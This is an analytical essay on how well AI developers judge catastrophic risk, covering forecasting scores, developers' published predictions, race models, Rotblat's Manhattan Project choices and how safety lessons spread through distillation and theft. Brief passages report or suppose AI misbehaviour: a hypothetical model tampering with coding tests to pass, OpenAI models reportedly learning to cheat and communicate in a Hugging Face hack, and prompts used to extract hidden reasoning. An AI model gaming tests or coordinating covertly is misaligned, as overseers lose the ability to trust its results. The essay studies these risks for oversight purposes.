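A lab that claims to judge risk better than its rivals could support the claim with a record of accurate predictions. Such a record would be convincing if it contained enough checkable predictions, and if skill at making them carried over to judging catastrophic risk. Developers have made few such predictions so far, and it is unclear how far the skill carries over.

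### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, like the one who gave the same chance of rain every day, without knowing anything about tomorrow. The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. A second forecaster who is also perfectly calibrated, but says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, scores 0.09.

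The Brier score encourages honesty, because someone who believes the probability is p but says q should expect to score worse by (q − p)². But the penalty is tiny for rare events. A lab that believed a disaster was 5% likely and said 0.5% would add only 0.002 to its expected score. Satopää and colleagues suspect that top forecasters in one tournament gave overconfident predictions close to zero because they wanted to come first. A logarithmic score would suit rare dangers better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so if the disaster occurred, a forecast of 0.5% would score 5.3 and one of 5% would score 3.0, compared with Brier scores of 0.99 and 0.90.

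### Bias, information and noise

You can't tell from a bad score alone what went wrong. Satopää and colleagues designed their model to separate bias, lack of information and noise. In the model, an event happens if the total of all the evidence for and against it, including evidence that has yet to appear, is above zero. A forecaster has an imperfect reading of that total. Bias is the average difference between the reading and the total. Information is how strongly the two vary together, from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing to 1 for one who knows everything. Noise is the rest of the variance in the reading.

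In the model, forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they knew about both and corrected for them, their forecasts would look just like those of people with less information and no bias or noise.

The data came from forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015, with more than 500 questions and 20,000 forecasters. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Satopää and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions that were open for 180 days or less, and focused on forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. The superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters from each year, who then worked in teams.

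| | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Lower noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, and better information for less than a fifth. Even a training course intended to reduce bias worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

This matters for leading labs because their main advantage is information. Suppose a lab has the superforecasters' information but the untrained individuals' noise, while an outsider has the reverse. If neither is biased and the events they predict happen half the time, the lab's Brier score under the model is 0.26, worse than the outsider's 0.24. The lab would have done better by always predicting 50%. Even if its information rose to 0.80, it would only match the outsider's score.

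Satopää and colleagues' method estimates averages for whole groups, so it can't measure a single lab's noise. Their comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions, and typically more than 50 forecasters from each group answered each question.

### How many predictions it takes

Simply counting right answers also takes a lot of questions. Suppose one forecaster is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and each answers n independent questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

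√((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / n) = √(0.37 / n).

The ten-point gap equals two standard errors if there are 148 questions. Even then, the observed gap would be smaller than that about half the time by chance. It would take about 300 questions to observe a gap of at least two standard errors four times out of five.

Very large differences take fewer questions to detect. By the same two-standard-error test, 15 questions are enough to distinguish a forecaster who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. This assumes the questions are independent, but predictions about AI tend to succeed or fail together. If a forecaster's errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, 150 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

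### What developers have predicted

Developers publish few predictions with a date and a clear test. Dario Amodei made the first four below on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. OpenAI announced the next two in an October 2025 livestream, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The last is from Anthropic's June 2026 account of how AI is speeding up its work.

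| Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | In "three to six months", "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | About 50% at Anthropic after seven months, by one outside estimate |
| March 2025 | In twelve months, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | More than 80% at Anthropic after fourteen months |
| March 2025 | On Anthropic's ASL-3 safety threshold: "We may actually hit that this year" | Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution |
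| March 2025 | In two to four years, models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields (70 or 80% confident) | Due between 2027 and 2029 |
| October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached this goal |
| October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 | Not yet due |
| June 2026 | Claude's code will be "strictly better" than human code at Anthropic "within the year" | Due by mid-2027 at the latest |

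Only one of the seven predictions came with a probability, so scoring the others takes some guesswork. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* treats Amodei's first prediction as a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of Anthropic's code within six months. At 65%, the Brier score is 0.12 if the prediction came true and 0.42 if it didn't.

How accurate Amodei's prediction was depends on what counts as code. Redwood Research estimated that seven months after the prediction, AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, but perhaps close to 90% if one-off scripts were included. Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it held on many teams, not uniformly. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 a spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%. Anthropic later explained that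 its leaders' figure of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while its figure of more than 80% covered only merged code and was conservative. The prediction was much less accurate outside Anthropic. Another article in Fortune (2026) said AI wrote 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses.

Amodei seems to have been right about the direction but to have set the date several months too early, at least for Anthropic. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders' six-month predictions were sound if given six to eighteen months. But the result is weak evidence about Amodei's judgment in general. Redwood Research's author, who had expected the prediction to fail, claimed a little over one "bit" of credit, which means having given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei gave it.

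OpenAI's success is hard to assess because, as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out, OpenAI chose and defined the goal itself and then judged its own results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had agreed on a test with an outside examiner in October 2025.

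Predictions about safety thresholds have a different problem, because developers sensibly act before the evidence is complete, and this can leave no clear outcome to compare with the prediction. Amodei described ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) as covering models that could let an unskilled person do weapons-related work that now takes something like a PhD in virology. When Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it had not established that the model needed them. OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026 on preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research because of what it expected from future models.

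### People misjudging their own speed

An experiment at METR offers better evidence about one kind of judgment that labs rely on. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

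| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers got the direction wrong even after doing the work. The two groups of experts, who could earn up to $50 each for accuracy, were further off. All the groups erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have helped.

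The result describes 16 people using the tools of early 2025, and it was soon out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), while 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the study often missed the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours hard to measure. METR concluded that the design no longer gave reliable results.

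Surveys are easier to run, but they depend on the same kind of self-assessment that failed in the first trial. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. If so, feedback on past errors can improve judgment, which is a good reason to record predictions and check them against results.

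### From capabilities to catastrophe

A good record of predictions about code or productivity might be weak evidence of how well a lab judges catastrophic risk, most obviously because catastrophes don't provide repeated outcomes. Suppose one lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. After ten years without one, the evidence would favour the first lab by only about 2.6 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the second lab by 10 to 1, but by then it would be too late to use the result.

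Companies can also influence what they predict. According to AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, OpenAI reorganised its research around the goal of having such an intern by then. Reaching that goal would therefore be evidence that OpenAI can carry out a plan, which is a different skill from judging a danger it doesn't control. Influence can also be harmful, since a lab that predicts few safety incidents could make the prediction come true by monitoring its models less.

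Forecasters who are accurate on near-term questions may not be accurate on longer-term ones. The tournament questions that Satopää and colleagues studied were resolved within months, and in the 2022 existential risk tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy was unrelated to how much they worried about long-term risks. A lab could predict its next model's test scores very well and still be wrong about whether a much stronger system would behave like its predecessors.

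These objections rule out scoring a lab's overall estimate of catastrophe, but the smaller judgments behind it can still be scored. A lab that thinks its safeguards are strong should expect outside attackers to fail, and a lab that thinks it understands its models should expect their behaviour to rarely surprise it. Both predictions can be proved wrong within months, even if no disaster occurs.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measurements that could settle such predictions, including incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' control, reviews of how well oversight has worked, and records of how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments. Some companies already publish related numbers. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its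 AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure that Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic and its rivals could predict next year's figure if Anthropic keeps the same definition of "leads".

### A minimal scorecard

A useful scorecard could start with five predictions per lab each quarter:

| What the lab predicts | Who determines the outcome |
|---|---|
| Whether its next model will pass a named test of dangerous abilities | An outside tester |
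| Whether an outside team will get round its monitoring within three weeks | That team |
| Whether it will have more than a stated number of serious incidents | An evaluator with access to its logs |
| Whether a promised safeguard will work by its due date | An outside tester |
| Whether new evidence will make it raise one of its risk ratings | An evaluator who has seen the ratings |

The lab would give a probability for each question and file it with an outside body before the relevant work began. Someone outside the labs should write the questions, since a lab that chose its own could get a good score by predicting the obvious. The incident question should count only if the evaluator finds that the lab's monitoring is at least as thorough as before. Labs should also answer comparable questions, because a good Brier score on easy questions may reflect worse judgment than a poorer score on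 hard ones.

Two panels of outside forecasters should answer the same questions, one with only public information and the other with access to the lab's internal evidence under a confidentiality agreement. If the panels were equally skilled, the difference between their scores would show how much the internal evidence improved the forecasts. Comparing the informed panel's score with the lab's would show how well the lab used that evidence. A lab that scored worse than the informed panel would have a reason to give outsiders' judgment more weight, even though it had collected the internal evidence itself.

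At twenty predictions a year, it would take more than seven years to tell a lab that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70%. Strong optimism could show up much sooner. Suppose a lab gave each of twenty independent bad outcomes a 10% chance, and six of them happened. If its probabilities had been correct, the chance of six or more would have been about 1%. Others could then adjust the lab's future estimates of similar risks upwards. They should also be more sceptical of its reassurances about stronger systems, though they couldn't tell from the scorecard how much more sceptical to be.

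## Knowledge of the risk and knowledge of rivals

A scorecard of that kind would measure how well a lab judges danger, but developers also act on what they expect others to do. In 2015, Sam Altman argued that someone other than Google should build AI first, and his argument depended on Google, or someone like it, building AI anyway. A lab could judge the danger of its own system perfectly and still make the wrong decision because it misjudged a rival.

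### A simple decision rule

Suppose a lab could build a powerful system before a certain rival does. The lab's version has a chance r of causing a catastrophe, and the rival's version has a chance R. If the lab holds back, the rival will go ahead with probability q. The chance of catastrophe is then r if the lab goes ahead and q × R if it holds back, so the lab should go ahead if

r < q × R.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the lab builds, and 20% if it holds back and its rival goes ahead. If the rival is 80% likely to go ahead, holding back leaves a 16% chance of catastrophe, which is higher than the 10% from building, so the lab should build. If the rival is only 40% likely to go ahead, holding back leaves an 8% chance, so the lab should stop. The two choices are equally risky when the rival is 50% likely to go ahead.

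The rule assumes that the lab cares only about avoiding a catastrophe, that a catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it, and that the rival adds no risk once the lab has built its system. Unlike the basic model of the curse, it lets the risk depend on who builds. If r and R were equal, the rule would never favour building, because holding back would be no riskier than building even if the rival were certain to go ahead. A lab that uses the rule to justify building is therefore claiming to be safer than its rival, and labs may be too quick to believe this about themselves.

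A lab may know that its own risk is exactly 10% but think its rival is 80% likely to go ahead when the true figure is 40%. It will then build, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 8% to 10%. Further study of its own models wouldn't reveal the mistake. The opposite mistake adds more risk in this example, because a lab that wrongly expects restraint holds back and accepts a 16% risk when building would have meant a 10% risk. Neither assuming the worst about a rival nor assuming the best is always the cautious choice.

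With several labs, however, errors about a rival push the group towards building. For example, five labs might each know that their own risk is 10% and face the same reckless rival, whose risk is 20%. The rival is 40% likely to go ahead if none of them does. Building would be safer only if that chance were above 50%, so all five should hold back. If their estimates of the chance have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, each lab has a 25% chance of putting it above 50%, and the chance that at least one of them builds is 77%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because the lab most alarmed about the rival decides for everyone, even though all five understand the danger perfectly.

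### What the rule leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that building first removes the rival's risk, because the rival might build its own system anyway. Suppose that system would add a separate 20% risk, and the rival is 80% likely to build it if the lab holds back. Going ahead then reduces the total risk only if it cuts that 80% to below a third.

Going ahead might instead provoke the rival. *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), a personal account by the president of the Federation of American Scientists, reports that after the bombing of Hiroshima Stalin demanded atomic weapons in the shortest possible time, because the balance of power "has been destroyed". Soviet scientists had until then worked only on a modest scale. The United States had started its project largely out of fear of Germany, but it ended up speeding up the Soviet programme.

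The lab's own risk can also depend on the rival. A system that would be 10% risky at a careful pace might be 18% risky if the lab had to hurry to finish first. That is more than the 16% risk of not building when the rival is 80% likely to build.

The rule also ignores the benefits of AI and the harm of living under a victorious rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a model of two states that choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause whatever the other does, and if they mostly fear losing, both race. In between, under some conditions, each state does what it expects the other to do.

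Under those conditions, expectations can be self-fulfilling. A state that races because it thinks its rival is 80% likely to race may cause the rival to race, and then conclude that it was right. Judgments about rivals are therefore harder to score than judgments about a model's test results, because nobody sees what the rival would have done if the state had not raced.

### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

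The physicist Joseph Rotblat foresaw a uranium bomb in 1939. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to push the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But he feared that German scientists would have fewer scruples. After Germany overran Poland, he began experiments in Liverpool, hoping that a British bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one.

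Rotblat was right about the physics but wrong about how far Germany would get. The Liverpool experiments showed that a bomb was feasible but would need an enormous industrial effort. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. The American laboratory at Los Alamos opened a few months later, and its scientists still feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

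When Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944, he concluded from how much the Americans were spending, and how far they still had to go, that Germany could hardly be doing better. But he couldn't rule out a German shortcut, so he stayed. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he says that James Chadwick, the physicist who headed the British team, told him in October 1944 that, according to intelligence reports, Germany was not working on a bomb. Most of his colleagues had no access to such reports. Rotblat resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

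According to a history cited by the Federation of American Scientists, intelligence had convinced the British by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, and it convinced the Americans a year later. When a British adviser told this to General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, Groves replied, "Well, you may be right, but I don't believe you."

Groves later said that he had to assume Germany was making a full effort to build a bomb until he had positive knowledge to the contrary. This was defensible at first, because a bomb in Hitler's hands would have been so much worse than one in Allied hands that even a modest chance of it could justify going ahead. In the rule above, if the rival's risk is 50% and one's own is 10%, any chance above 20% that the rival proceeds is enough to justify proceeding. But this policy is reasonable only if new evidence about the rival can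 end it.

Most of the Manhattan Project scientists kept working on the bomb after the German threat had gone. Rotblat lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying in *Rotblat Account*. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to shorten the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. An AI company that starts building because of a rival could similarly acquire investors, staff and ambitions that keep it going after the rival has dropped out.

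Rotblat also misjudged his own side. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Bostrom and colleagues note that he came to think he had underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Someone who joins a project to stop a rival also needs to predict what the project's owners will do if they win.

### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race safer

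Better information about rivals would have helped Rotblat, but it can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all teams.

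Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The rival can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The rival therefore has no incentive to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 1, the leader chooses complete safety.

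If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut the most corners and strong ones are careful, even when a rival happens to be close behind. If teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
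| Its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rival's. Once teams know their own strength, also learning their rival's raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second. When each team knows only its own strength, the winner takes large risks only if both teams are weak, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. When both strengths are public, the winner takes large risks if the two teams are close in strength, even if neither is weak.

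In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a similar race between two states. The state with the higher score wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

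More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, knowing the rival's capability makes the race riskier only if decisiveness, m, is above about 6. Below that, it makes the race safer, because closely matched states have less reason to cut corners and weak states can see that racing is futile. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, so openness about capabilities could help at first and do harm later.

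They illustrate this with two races from the 1950s. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans then launched their own satellite within four months. In the missile race, Soviet strength was secret and Khrushchev exaggerated it. The US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The American arsenal still grew to more than 1,000 by 1965. These cases are weak tests of the model. In the missile race, for example, the Americans were wrong about who was behind, whereas states in the model have accurate beliefs about how strong a rival is likely to be.

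Both models also assume that every developer knows exactly how much risk a given safety level carries, but nobody knows this for frontier AI. They also assume that everyone has already entered the race, so they can't show whether a late entrant should join. In their basic versions, only the winner's safety matters, but AI companies that fall behind usually keep releasing models. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the risk rises when the loser's safety counts too, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

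It is unclear how decisive a small lead in AI would be, and therefore whether a lab should want its rivals to know how strong it is. METR's report that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed could persuade a distant competitor to stop trying to catch up, but it could also lead a close one to cut its safety testing.

### Who knows what

The decision rule needs several pieces of information that different people hold. The best-informed in each case are probably as follows.

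| Question | Who probably knows most | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| How risky is the lab's own system? | The lab and evaluators it admits | Evidence about much stronger systems |
| How risky is the rival's system? | The rival | A reason to be honest about it |
| Could a foreign rival build it? | Intelligence agencies | Technical expertise |
| Would the rival go ahead? | The rival's leaders and government | A settled plan |

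Some of these questions need both technical and secret knowledge. During the war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the American project was so secret that military intelligence couldn't learn enough about atomic energy to analyse German progress. The project eventually set up its own intelligence mission. Rotblat's interview gives an example of using both kinds of knowledge. Chadwick passed on intelligence reports of strange German construction on the Channel coast, which raised fears of radioactive attacks on London. Rotblat calculated that Germany could not make enough radioactive material to do much damage.

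Governments today may have a similar problem with AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. Governments were usually slow to react, and companies often stressed safety to them while giving it low priority internally. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common moves. The games show how informed people expect a race to go, which is weaker evidence than the record of a real race. But theft, like distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), would make a lab's estimate of its lead unreliable, because the lab may not know what its rivals have taken.

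A lab should therefore usually defer to intelligence agencies about a foreign rival's plans, and the agencies should defer to the lab about its models. Neither should defer to the other's conclusion about whether to build. Suppose a lab and an agency both put the rival's risk at 20%. The lab correctly puts its own risk at 10% but thinks the rival is 80% likely to go ahead. The agency correctly thinks the rival is 40% likely to go ahead but puts the lab's risk at only 2%.

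| Whose figures | Risk if the lab builds | Risk if it holds back | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's | 10% | 16% | Build |
| The agency's | 2% | 8% | Build |
| The average of each figure | 6% | 12% | Build |
| The lab's for its own risk, the agency's for the rival | 10% | 8% | Stop |

The lab and the agency agree on the decision, but both are wrong. Voting would not reveal the mistake, so they need to exchange their separate estimates.

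Agencies can have biases of their own. The US Air Force, which overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, stood to gain from a larger American missile programme. A lab that wants permission to build might likewise welcome an alarming report about a foreign competitor and question a reassuring one, as Groves did.

Governments can also change what a rival does, which labs mostly cannot. If an agreement that both sides could verify cut the rival's chance of going ahead from 80% to 40%, the lab in the first example should stop, even though its own system would be no more dangerous than before.

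## Whether knowledge of risks spreads with capability

A lab deciding whether to build a system before a rival does needs to estimate how dangerous the rival's system would be. That depends partly on how much the rival has learned about the dangers. The leading labs learned much of what they know from their own failures, but a competitor can now reach similar capabilities without having had those failures or heard about them.

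### How far behind the late entrants are

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the easiest late entrants to measure. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It compares the gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

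How far open-weight models lag depends on what one measures. Epoch AI found that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities and about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* estimated the gap at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All these figures compare released models, so they exclude any models the leading labs have not released.

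Even eight months leaves little time for a warning to arrive. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came out sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered, which is almost as long as the average lag Epoch AI estimates. Someone also has to notice a problem before anyone can publish a warning. Anthropic had a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months. If a leader takes that long to notice a flaw, a competitor four months behind will have had similar capabilities for seven months before anyone can warn it.

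### What each channel passes on

A late entrant can learn from the leaders in at least six ways. The entries below are rough judgments. "Tacit judgment" means a sense, learned through experience and hard to write down, of which odd results to worry about.

| Channel | Skill | Safety methods | Records of failures | Tacit judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Much | Some | Few | Little |
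| Open weights | Nearly all of one model's | Little | None | None |
| Hired staff | Much | Depends on their old jobs | What they remember and may repeat | Much |
| Distillation | Selected skills | Little | None | None |
| Stolen secrets | Much | Little, unless the thief wants them | Few | Little |
| System cards and risk reports | Little | Outlines | Some | Little |

Chinese labs publish many details of their models. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that China's open approach helps its labs improve their models faster. But papers mostly report what worked, so a team that repeats a successful training method from a paper may never hear about earlier versions that made a model deceptive.

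Open weights let a newcomer test a finished model as much as it likes, which is a good way to learn what the model can do. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Any developer with the weights could have run a similar test, but the weights don't include a history of the training runs that went wrong.

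New staff can bring tacit judgment to a company, but only the kind it hires for. When xAI introduced itself in 2023, it listed its team's technical achievements. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

Theft probably also spreads capability more than knowledge of risks. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A thief who wants to sell secrets will look for designs that make AI better or cheaper, and has less reason to copy a log of safety incidents.

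Developers are supposed to spread knowledge of risk through risk reports and system cards, which they publish alongside new models. They sometimes also publish important lessons in reports on particular incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that the models involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had learned to cheat and communicate because of how OpenAI accidentally trained them, according to an MIT Technology Review story listed by Newsroom America. METR published its own investigation, and in September its president discussed the incident and similar risks across the industry in written evidence to the US Senate (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In October the NSA, an American intelligence agency, released guidance on preparing for incidents in AI training and testing. Most of this material was free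 to read, including for developers that entered the field late.

### Why copying a model doesn't copy its makers' experience

In distillation, a developer writes questions, collects a stronger "teacher" model's answers, keeps the useful ones and trains a "student" model to answer in the same way. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models further.

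Suppose a leading lab's model learned during training to pass coding tests by tampering with them. The lab noticed, repaired the tests, and released a model that almost never cheats. A competitor that distils this model will collect code that doesn't cheat, and may well end up with a model that rarely cheats either. But the competitor won't find out that cheating was a problem, or how the lab detected it. If it then trains its model further on its own coding tests, it could easily repeat the lab's original mistake.

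The teacher's outputs also reveal little about rare misbehaviour that remains. If the teacher misbehaves in one answer out of every 100,000, a set of 10,750 answers has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. A million answers would contain about ten, but a developer looking for useful answers might discard them, or train on them without noticing.

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, warns that distilled models may not keep the original models' safety guardrails. If a model were distilled only on mathematics, for instance, its training data would contain few examples of the original model refusing to help build a weapon.

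### The dispute over Chinese distillation

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said the companies used fraudulent accounts and resellers to hide their identities. Some prompts asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, to extract reasoning that its developer keeps hidden.

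Caixin Global (2026) reports that the agencies also accused Moonshot of using data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. If the accusation is true, some of Fable 5's skills reached a competitor in less than seven weeks, before Anthropic published its August risk report.

China's Ministry of Commerce had rejected an earlier American accusation about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). The US government accepts that some distillation is legitimate. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), President Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios says distillation plays a "vital role" in open AI development, but objects to large-scale, covert copying.

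It is less clear how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it part of the reason for China's rapid progress (Just Security). Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, which might help explain why open models are further behind on private tests than on public ones. But tuning a model to public tests would have the same effect.

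A developer that caught up through its own engineering is likely to know more about risk than one that copied most of its progress by distilling other developers' models, because it has done more training runs of its own and probably had more failures to learn from. The more a developer relied on distillation, the less we can infer from its models' capabilities about how well it understands the dangers.

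The agencies also recommend that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. This could make the problem worse, because a student model trained on those answers could have flaws that its developer has no reason to suspect.

### How late entrants handle safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, published its latest index in July 2026. It collected evidence available up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven independent experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average across six areas, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. Three of the areas appear here.

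| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | D+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D | 2.01 |
| Meta | D− | D+ | F | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | C− | F | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F | F | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | D− | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | 0.33 |

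In the Future of Life Institute's assessment, Z.ai and Alibaba did almost as well as OpenAI and Google DeepMind on current harms, a category that relies heavily on how models behave in standard tests. They failed on risk assessment, which covers how companies look for dangerous capabilities and whether they let outsiders check. This would be expected if good behaviour spread more easily than knowledge of risk. However, the institute relies mainly on public information and often can't tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. Alibaba didn't answer the institute's survey, but Z.ai failed despite answering it.

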